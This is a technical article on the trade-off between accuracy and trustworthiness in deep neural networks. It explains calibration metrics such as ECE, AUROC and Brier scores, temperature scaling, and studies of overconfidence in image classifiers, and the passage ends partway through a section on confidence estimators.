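# The trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness in deep networks

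## How accuracy and trustworthiness are measured

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. These networks label photographs, analyse medical scans and generate text. Their quality is usually measured by accuracy, the share of their predictions that are correct.

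Accuracy is measured over many predictions, but users need to know how far to rely on each one, as when a doctor receives a machine's reading of a scan. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way. This works only if the network's output indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Trustworthiness here means how well a user can tell when a prediction will be correct. Fairness and privacy, which are often included under the same term, are separate matters. A network can become more accurate but less trustworthy in this sense, so the two need separate measures.

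### From logits to confidence

Much of the research concerns classifiers, networks that pick one answer from a fixed list of K classes. For each input the last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which may be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that they add up to 1:

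p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the logit of class k. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, in this case "cat". By default, that probability, 0.844, also serves as the confidence, meaning the estimated chance that the prediction is correct.

One reason for this default is that the network has already computed the number. Another is that classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that log loss, averaged over all possible data, is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The top probability would then be exactly the chance that the prediction is right. Real networks learn from a finite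 set of examples, so they are not guaranteed to reach this minimum.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, object to the default measure of confidence, the largest class probability. Because it is always the highest of the probabilities, wrong answers tend to get high confidence too. In a small network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably. A common alternative is the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all of the probability and high when several share it. Entropy and the largest probability put cases in the same order when there are two classes, but Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, points out that they can disagree when there are three or more.

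### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Among all predictions made at confidence p, a fraction p should be correct:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence should be right. If fewer are right, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and if more are, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and Brom stresses that we cannot infer anything about a single prediction from it.

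Two hypothetical models that each make 100 predictions illustrate the measures. Model A makes 50 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 40 right, then makes 50 at 0.6 confidence and gets 30 right. Model B makes all 100 predictions at 0.99 confidence and gets 80 right. Model B is more accurate, at 80% compared with 70% for Model A.

The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

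ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and n the number overall. Model A is overconfident by 0.1 in its upper group and exactly right in its lower one, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Model B has a single group with a gap of 0.99 − 0.80, and an ECE of 0.19. By this measure the more accurate model is nearly four times worse.

ECE can miss miscalibration because gaps in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a bin holds ten predictions at 0.82 confidence, all correct, and ten at 0.88, seven of them correct, its confidence and accuracy both average 0.85. The bin then adds nothing to ECE, although each half is off by 0.18. Narrower bins would separate the halves, but each would hold so few cases that chance alone would produce gaps. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, concludes that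 no choice of bins both averages away the noise and keeps enough detail to locate the miscalibration. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins therefore mean little. A low overall ECE can also hide a group of cases on which the classifier is badly miscalibrated.

The deeper limitation of ECE, which better estimation would not fix, is that a model can score zero even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose B is right 80% of the time and an engineer resets its confidence to 0.8 on every case. Its ECE is now zero. A user correctly learns that each answer has an 80% chance of being right, but gets no help in telling the 80 good answers in every 100 from the 20 bad ones. More generally, Simeone notes that a predictor that returns the overall frequency of each outcome, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative.

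### Error ranking

What the repaired B lacks is error ranking, the placing of correct predictions above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simple reading. Draw one correct and one wrong prediction at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with half credit for a tie:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

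where C⁺ is the confidence of the correct prediction and C⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what chance would give.

Model A has 70 correct and 30 wrong predictions, which makes 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 800 pairs (40 correct at 0.9 against 20 wrong at 0.6), the wrong prediction has the higher confidence in 300, and the remaining 1,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half, model A's AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. In model B every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the reset.

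*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares two simulated models that rank their predictions by confidence in the same order, but the second model's confidences all lie between 0.9 and 1. The second model is overconfident, yet both have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

This also happens in practical applications. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods for classifying clinical text. The most accurate of its four baselines, at 76.7%, had an AUROC of only 0.584 for detecting its own errors. Researchers disagree about whether calibration improves error detection. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reports a claim by Zhu and colleagues that most calibration techniques harm error detection because they bring the confidences of right and wrong answers closer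 together, but it argues that suitable techniques can help in certain tasks.

Many papers add a stricter figure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection. One lowers the confidence threshold until 95% of the correct predictions pass, and then counts what share of the wrong ones pass with them. For model A a threshold of 0.9 passes only 40 of the 70 correct predictions, or 57%. Getting to 95% means going down to 0.6, where every wrong prediction passes as well, so the rate is 100%, the same as for B. A's modest advantage in AUROC vanishes at this end of the scale. (Some papers treat the errors as the thing to detect and count false alarms among correct predictions. The switch leaves AUROC as it was but can change this rate.)

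AUROC should be compared between models with care, because each model's figure is based on its own set of mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns that this difference alone can bias a comparison. Comparing different confidence scores on the same classifier gives the cleanest evidence.

### Answering only some of the cases

Error ranking matters in practice because a system can decline to answer. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and hands the other cases to a person or a slower model. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

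*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured both accuracy and trustworthiness on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.92% accuracy. The classifier's largest output probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.923, and entropy performed practically the same. With an entropy threshold set to keep the error rate below 5%, the system classified 84.82% of the 10,000 test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. By subtraction, the roughly 1,500 images it declined to classify contained about three quarters of all the errors. The study covers only one training run of one network on one dataset.

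The observed error was well below the target because Gogulapati chose the threshold using a cautious statistical upper bound on the error rate. Simply taking the threshold at which a calibration sample seems to meet the target is riskier. When Brom did this with models that choose among options described in text, the threshold did not achieve the intended accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

A model with a worse trust signal can still be the better choice, depending on how much more accurate it is and how many cases people can check. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 50 of the 100 cases and corrects every error she sees. With A, she checks the 0.6 group, corrects 20 errors and leaves 10. B's confidence doesn't help her choose, so she checks cases at random, corrects about 10 errors and also leaves about 10. If she has time for fewer than 50 checks, B leaves fewer errors than A. If B were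 right only 75% of the time, it would leave 12 or 13 errors after 50 checks, more than A.

Calibration lets an engineer choose the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. For a calibrated model, Brom derives the rule that an answer should be accepted when its confidence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs as much as eight reviews, the threshold is 0.875. Model B's original confidence is above this threshold on every case, so all its answers are accepted, and its errors cost the equivalent of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 reviews per case. After its confidence is reset to 0.8, every case goes to review, at a cost of 1 review per case. The reset therefore saves the equivalent of 0.6 reviews per case, even though B still cannot sort its right answers from its wrong ones.

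Researchers often condense the results at all possible thresholds into one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve. This area falls when the ranking improves, but also when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. A popular correction subtracts the best area attainable with the same number of errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the corrected figure still varies with accuracy.

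These measurements may not hold for data unlike the data they were made on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network is used on and the data it was trained on, caused for example by a new hospital's scanner, a different season or another language. Brom used English requests to set a threshold for accepting answers from a commercial model, Jev 1.13, so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be correct. The same threshold achieved that accuracy in 8 of 51 other locales (a locale is a language as people use it in one country).

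### Scores that combine calibration and refinement

A low ECE is easy to achieve on its own, as B's reset showed, and AUROC does not depend on the values of the probabilities. Proper scoring rules measure both calibration and discrimination. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

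Log loss is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Take the outcome to be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let q be the true chance of being right. A forecast of p then has the expected Brier penalty

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting q. The second term does not depend on p. It is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1, meaning that the outcome is certain in the cases given that forecast.

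Averaged over all predictions, the first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. Refinement error is low when a model sorts its predictions into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Every proper score can be split this way, a result that *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, credits to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. The two models' scores split as follows.

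| | Model A | Model B | B reset to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.160 |
| – calibration error | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0 |
| – refinement error | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Log loss | 0.609 | 0.929 | 0.500 |

The two proper scores rank the original models differently. Model B is slightly better by the Brier score, but model A is much better by log loss. This is because the log loss penalty for a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence is 4.6, while the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. Choosing between the scores therefore involves judging how bad a confident mistake is.

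B has the lower refinement error, even though it cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because its uncertainty is lower. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines refinement error as uncertainty minus sharpness. Uncertainty is the error of a forecaster who knows only the overall frequency, and sharpness is the improvement that comes from telling cases apart. Refinement error is 0.21 − 0.01 for A and 0.16 − 0 for B, so B's advantage comes entirely from lower uncertainty. Uncertainty is ordinarily the same for every model on a dataset, because it depends only on the true labels. Here the outcome is whether the model's own answer was right, so the more accurate model has lower uncertainty. A model can therefore get a good proper score from accuracy with hardly any separation. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026)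 accordingly treats decision quality, calibration and ranking as three distinct questions.

Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error, the two components of log loss, also reached their lowest points at different times while a network trained on CIFAR-10. The usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest total loss therefore minimizes neither. They propose training for refinement alone and correcting calibration afterwards, which works because calibration error is the part of the loss that can be removed by adjusting the probabilities after training.

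### Where a repair can go

Engineers can repair a poor trust signal in three ways. They can train the main network (the deployed network that does the task) differently, for instance by adding a penalty for miscalibration to its loss, as Huang (2026) does in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*. They can leave its weights unchanged and adjust its output after training with a function fitted on held-out examples. This is called post-hoc calibration and includes temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. Or they can freeze the main network and add an observer, a separate model that uses the network's input, internal activations or output to estimate whether its prediction is correct, as Corbière and colleagues did.

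## Image classifiers that grew deeper and overconfident

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that newer, much more accurate networks were no longer well calibrated. The claim that deep networks have a trade-off between accuracy and calibration goes back to their paper.

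The lead comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. LeNet, a five-layer network based on a 1998 design, classified 55.1% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a later design in which signals can skip over layers, classified 72.2% correctly and had an ECE of 16.53%. If the ResNet was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 89%, the sum of its accuracy and its ECE.

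On CIFAR-10, the difference in ECE was small in absolute terms but large relative to the networks' error rates. LeNet had an ECE of 3.02% and an error rate of 15.57%, while the ResNet had an ECE of 4.60% and an error rate of 6.21%. A network that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate. LeNet's ECE was about a fifth of that level, and the ResNet's was about three quarters.

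The ResNet still made better probabilistic predictions overall. Its log loss on CIFAR-100 was 1.50, against 1.66 for LeNet, because it misclassified far fewer images. The loss would have been much lower if the ResNet's confidence had matched its accuracy.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

LeNet and the ResNet differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also tested the effects of depth and width separately. They trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-100, each with 64 filters per layer (a filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image). They then fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters per layer. Adding layers or filters could lower the error rate, but it also raised ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

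Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a steady range, makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, whether the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) was low or high.

The most informative experiment varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The best networks of 2015 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with different amounts. Accuracy suffered with too little or too much, but calibration kept improving as weight decay rose well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore leaves a network less well calibrated than it could be.

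Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Changing a network's depth or weight decay also changes how closely it fits its training images, and they use that fit to explain overconfidence.

### How log loss keeps raising confidence

Suppose the earlier example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, is a training photograph of a cat. The probability of "cat" is 0.844, which gives a log loss of 0.17. The image is already classified correctly, so its contribution to accuracy can't increase, but its loss can still fall. If training doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.980 and the loss drops to 0.02. Scaling the logits up further would keep lowering the loss, which never reaches zero for finite logits. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, raising confidence is the main way left to lower the loss.

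The same weights process every image, so the growth also affects images outside the training set. For example, doubling all the weights and constants of the last layer doubles the logits of every image, including those the network gets wrong. If ten test images all receive logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, and seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a fox, their average log loss is 0.87. After the doubling, the network still answers "cat" for all ten and is right about seven, but its confidence rises to 0.98 and the average log loss to 1.42.

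Guo and colleagues saw accuracy improve while the predicted probabilities got worse in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a method that skips randomly chosen layers during training. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then rose while error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%.

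This account fits most of the experiments. A larger network fits its training images more easily and so reaches the stage at which further training can only raise its confidence. Weight decay penalises the large weights that produce large logits. Batch normalisation fits the account less well, and Guo and colleagues say it is difficult to pinpoint how it affects the final predictions.

Users can probably get the extra accuracy without the inflated logits, because they can shrink the logits after training without changing any prediction. The training curve does not prove that the extra accuracy required inflated logits.

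### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

q(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The network still predicts "cat", because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest, and the softmax gives the largest logit the highest probability. Changing the temperature therefore never changes the predicted class or the accuracy. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a T below 1 concentrates them.

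Engineers choose T by minimising log loss on held-out images. Write β for 1/T. The log loss of an image whose true class is y is then

log [exp(βz(1)) + … + exp(βz(K))] − βz(y)

and its derivative with respect to β is

q(1)z(1) + … + q(K)z(K) − z(y)

The sum is what the true class's logit would be on average if the model's probabilities were correct, and z(y) is the true class's actual logit. At the best T, the two are equal on average over the held-out images. For the ten images above, the true classes have an average logit of (7 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1) / 10 = 3.3. At T = 1 the sum is about 3.65, so the model is overconfident. Raising T to about 1.56 lowers the sum to 3.3 and the confidence to 0.70, which is the share of cats.

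Guo and colleagues also derive the softmax with a temperature from this balance. They look for the probabilities with the highest total entropy (the least committed ones) among all those for which the expected and actual logits agree on average. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the balance condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives −log q(k) + λz(k) + constant = 0, so q(k) is proportional to exp(λz(k)), which is temperature scaling with T = 1/λ.

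Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the method to Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. They also show that the loss is a convex function of β, with a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. If it classifies all of them correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. The same problem occurs in training, because scaling up the logits on correctly classified images always lowers log loss. If the held-out set is too small, the network may classify every image in it correctly by chance, and the fitted temperature then makes overconfidence worse. They suggest ruling out any T below 1 as a simple safeguard.

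On CIFAR-100 the results were as follows.

| | LeNet, 5 layers | ResNet, 110 layers | ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 55.1% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ECE before | 4.85% | 16.53% | 12.67% |
| ECE after | 2.02% | 1.26% | 0.96% |
| Log loss before | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Log loss after | 1.66 | 1.04 | 0.86 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the ResNet with stochastic depth from 12.67% to 0.96%. It also reduced the plain ResNet's log loss by nearly a third but barely reduced LeNet's. After scaling, the deep networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than LeNet. On ImageNet, the method reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%.

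More flexible corrections did worse. Matrix scaling replaces the single number with a full linear transformation of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters on 5,000 images. For the ResNet with stochastic depth, ECE rose to 20.09% and the error rate rose from 24.9% to 35.1%. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar ones, lowered ECE to 2.46% but raised the error rate to 33.8%. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a predicted class.

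Vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each class, ended up with nearly the same factor for all of them. This is good evidence for the growing-logits explanation. If the networks had been overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others, separate factors should have helped. Most of the miscalibration seems to have come from logits that were too large by a common factor.

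### What one temperature cannot repair

Suppose a two-class network gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is right on 90% of sharp photographs and 70% of blurred ones, with equal numbers of each. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers every confidence to 0.8, which is the overall accuracy, and ECE falls from 0.1 to 0. The network is now underconfident by 0.1 on sharp photographs and overconfident by 0.1 on blurred ones. A user still can't tell from the confidence that the blurred ones need checking. No temperature would help, because images with the same logits get the same confidence at every temperature.

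With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of cases by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change. For example, one image might have a probability of 0.55 for its top class and 0.45 for a single rival, while another has 0.60 for its top class and the other 0.40 spread evenly over 99 classes. At T = 2, the first image's confidence is 0.53 and the second's is 0.11, so their order reverses. Such changes may help or harm error ranking. The fitting procedure does not optimize error ranking, and adjusting a single parameter leaves little room to improve it.

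The fitted temperature may also be wrong under distribution shift, which Guo and colleagues assume away.

### Margins and sharpness during training

Temperature scaling corrects the logits after training has made the network overconfident. Several papers from 2026 examine whether training itself can produce better-calibrated confidence. Their evidence comes mostly from small images such as those in CIFAR.

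Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, describe the growth of logits in terms of margins. The margin m of an image is the logit of its true class minus the highest of the other logits, so it is positive when the network is right. Suppose the network classifies every training image correctly. Accuracy is then 1 in every bin, and ECE is simply the average of 1 minus the confidence. For a single image, 1 minus the confidence lies between exp(−m)/K and (K − 1)exp(−m). With Q for the average of exp(−m) over the training images, this gives

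Q/K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q

As training increases the margins, Q shrinks, and the training ECE must shrink with it. A misclassified test image has a negative margin, and nothing in training makes that margin grow. So a network can be badly overconfident on new images even when it is almost perfectly calibrated on its training images, and checking calibration on the training data won't reveal the problem.

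Morosini and colleagues proved that, if there is a bound on how much the weights can move the logits, Q also limits sharpness, a measure of how strongly the training loss curves when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. ECE and sharpness should therefore rise and fall together. To test this, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10, using five optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. On training images, the correlation between ECE and sharpness ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. On test images, sharpness was not a dependable guide to calibration, because the correlation varied widely between optimisers. It was at least 0.96 for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and SAM, which is designed to find flat regions of the loss, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, a newer optimiser.

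Sharpness is probably not the cause of miscalibration either. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary training did, but training ECE peaked at about the same level. Muon and a method that deletes the steepest directions from each update lowered the peak, although neither led to flat regions of the loss. Morosini and colleagues conclude that calibration on the training data depends more on how training moves through steep directions than on where training ends up.

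CalMO adds two penalties to log loss to make large margins hold around the training images as well as on them. One penalises predictions that change when the pixels are altered slightly in the most harmful way, and the other penalises margins that depend steeply on the pixels. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, CalMO reduced test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. With SAM, it reduced ECE only from 2.0% to 1.7%.

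SAM with ordinary log loss came within 0.1 points of Muon's ECE with CalMO and was more accurate, at 85.0%. In this experiment, changing the optimiser improved calibration about as much as changing the loss. No network classified more than 86% of the test images correctly, compared with 94% for the 110-layer ResNet of 2017. Morosini and colleagues note that measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation, which limits them to small networks and datasets, and they do not claim that their bounds are tight.

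### Calibration at the expense of refinement

Label smoothing also stops logits from growing indefinitely. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a lower value, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. Once the logits reach a certain size, increasing them further raises the loss instead of lowering it.

Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, tested whether methods such as label smoothing reduce a network's refinement, meaning its ability to tell cases apart. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Label smoothing reduced ECE from 21.7% to 9.2% and barely changed accuracy, which went from 47.6% to 47.8%. But the area under the curve, their measure of refinement, fell from 94.0% to 92.1%.

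They conclude that common calibration methods often reduce refinement, but their results are mixed. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced ECE to 6.1% and raised the area under the curve to 95.8%. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, label smoothing hardly changed the area under the curve and nearly doubled ECE. The results for temperature scaling on the uneven dataset are inconclusive. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, yet accuracy differs by two points between the scaled and unscaled networks, so the figures must come from different networks.

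It is also unclear how far these figures measure error ranking, because the paper describes the area under the curve as a measure of error ranking in one place and of separation between classes in another. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, the area exceeds 98% while accuracy is 74%, which suggests that it measures separation between classes.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that the conflict is avoidable, because lowering calibration error has to raise refinement error only if their sum, the Brier score, stays fixed. Their method, RefCal, first trains the network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation and images of different classes far apart. It then freezes these layers and trains a last layer with a calibration method. Combined with label smoothing on the uneven dataset, RefCal reached an ECE of 8.8% and an area under the curve of 96.7%. Accuracy also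 rose by 11 points to 58.9%, so some of the improvement may come from a better classifier. The first stage alone takes 1,000 passes through the data. With mixup on the ordinary CIFAR-100, however, RefCal raised ECE from 5.5% to 27.0%.

### Training the calibrator with the network

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the correction and the main network together. Their method, COG, uses ordinary log loss and the same training images for both, but the correction learns more slowly than the rest. The correction can be a temperature or a matrix. In the simplest version, COG-FC, the correction is the network's own last layer, so the method adds no parameters and needs no held-out images to fit a calibrator.

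The experiments used 101-layer ResNets trained on three sets of small images. On CIFAR-100, COG-FC had a log loss of 1.08 and an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 2.98 and 65.0% for standard training. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss of standard training to 1.78. On CIFAR-10, COG-FC and temperature scaling both had a log loss of 0.38, and COG-FC was slightly less accurate than standard training, at 89.9% against 90.5%.

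Much of the large gain on CIFAR-100 may come from other training settings. With COG-FC, Kalampalikis and colleagues started most of the network at ten times the baseline's learning rate, then divided the rate by ten every ten passes. After 40 of the 300 passes it was a ten-thousandth of its starting value, so training had practically stopped and the logits had little time to grow. Their baseline also seems weak. Temperature scaling left it with an ECE of about 19%, whereas Guo and colleagues got close to 1% on the same dataset. In another experiment, with a vision transformer, a different type of network, COG-FC started from the baseline's learning rate. Its log loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.76, the same as with temperature scaling.

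Joint training did not make the network more reliable on altered images either. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise and blur, COG-FC's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for the baseline. COG-FC's log loss was 1.57. Temperature scaling's was lower, at 1.19, but still three times its value on clean images.

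## ImageNet models after 2020

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues compared in 2017 were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. From about 2020, engineers also used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and share information among all of them. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared recent image classifiers and found that accuracy and calibration had improved together. The newest models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions.

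In older networks, calibration worsened as the networks grew and as the test images became less like the training images. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that neither size nor the amount of pretraining (training on a larger set of images before the task itself) fully explained why newer models behaved differently. According to the survey, Minderer and colleagues also found that models that were better calibrated on ordinary test images were better calibrated on images less like the training images. Later results contradict both findings, at least as general rules.

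### 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 publicly available pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used Spearman correlations, which run from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), to compare accuracy with calibration, measured by ECE, and error ranking, measured by AUROC. Across all the models, accuracy had a correlation of nearly zero with ECE and 0.03 with AUROC, so a model's accuracy gave almost no information about its calibration or error ranking.

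Within families of similar networks, the correlations were often strong, but some were positive and others negative. In this selection, a positive correlation means that the more accurate members of a family had better calibration or error ranking.

| Family | Models | Accuracy and calibration | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
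| Vision transformers, best-performing group | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.45 | −0.70 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |

RegNetY models follow the 2017 pattern almost perfectly, with higher accuracy accompanying worse calibration, while XCiT models show the reverse. The link is weak even among ResNets, which Guo and colleagues used as their main example. Some of these families are small, so their exact correlations should be given little weight, but the sign varies across too many families for any one of them to explain the disagreement.

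As XCiT networks became more accurate, their calibration improved, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Across all 523 models, calibration (measured by ECE) and error ranking (measured by AUROC) agreed moderately, with a correlation of −0.44 (negative because a lower ECE is better).

The differences in error ranking greatly affected selective prediction. The model with the highest AUROC, a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16-384, reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with the lowest AUROC, did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. At low coverage, its error rate rose as the confidence threshold became stricter, so its most confident answers were wrong more often than those with slightly lower confidence.

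EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer, so it would be the better choice when the model must classify every image. But ViT-B/32-SAM's accuracy exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so it would be better when a person can classify half of the images and the model must make very few errors on the rest.

### Distillation and other training choices

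Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and differed in only one training method. Distillation improved both AUROC and ECE the most. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce both the correct labels and the probabilities given by a teacher network. Students improved even when the teacher was much worse on both measures.

In one set of pairs, engineers made networks smaller by removing parts and then using distillation, with the original network as the teacher. The smaller networks gave better uncertainty estimates than their teachers. Removing parts without distillation brought no improvement, which suggests that the distillation was responsible. Galil and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that a teacher's probabilities can show that an image is ambiguous, which an ordinary label cannot, but this does not easily explain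 why poor teachers worked so well.

Pretraining had a much smaller effect, raising AUROC by only 0.16 points on a scale of 100 and improving ECE slightly in eight pairs of vision transformers. Plex L, a vision transformer pretrained on 4 billion images and designed partly to give good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 87.7. ViT-L/16-384 had 88.5, with fewer parameters and a smaller pretraining set.

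Architecture does not fully explain the success of the vision transformers either, because only some ways of training them worked. Galil and colleagues list the settings of seven training recipes, three of which produced excellent trust signals. They could not find the cause. The only candidate they had not ruled out was the batch size, the number of images used for each weight update. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others, a difference they think may be too small to have such a large effect.

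They consider elaborate alterations of the training images an unlikely explanation because two of the successful recipes did not use them. This shows only that a network can succeed without such alterations, which might still have harmed the others. All four unsuccessful recipes in their list used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match, and none of the successful recipes did. Seven recipes are too few to tell whether CutMix, batch size or something else was the cause, but there is other evidence that mixed labels damage error ranking.

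### Confidence that is too low

This evidence comes from Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, who asked whether engineers could repair networks such as EfficientNet-V2-XL without retraining them. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and changed only the calculation that turns logits into a confidence score. In their most effective method, one subtracts the average logit m from every logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, and takes the largest result as the score:

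score = max over k of (z(k) − m) / [Σ |z(j) − m|^p]^(1/p)

The exponent p is a single number fitted on held-out images. A larger p gives the largest logits more influence on the measure of size. Selective prediction requires only a ranking of predictions, so it doesn't matter that the score is not a probability.

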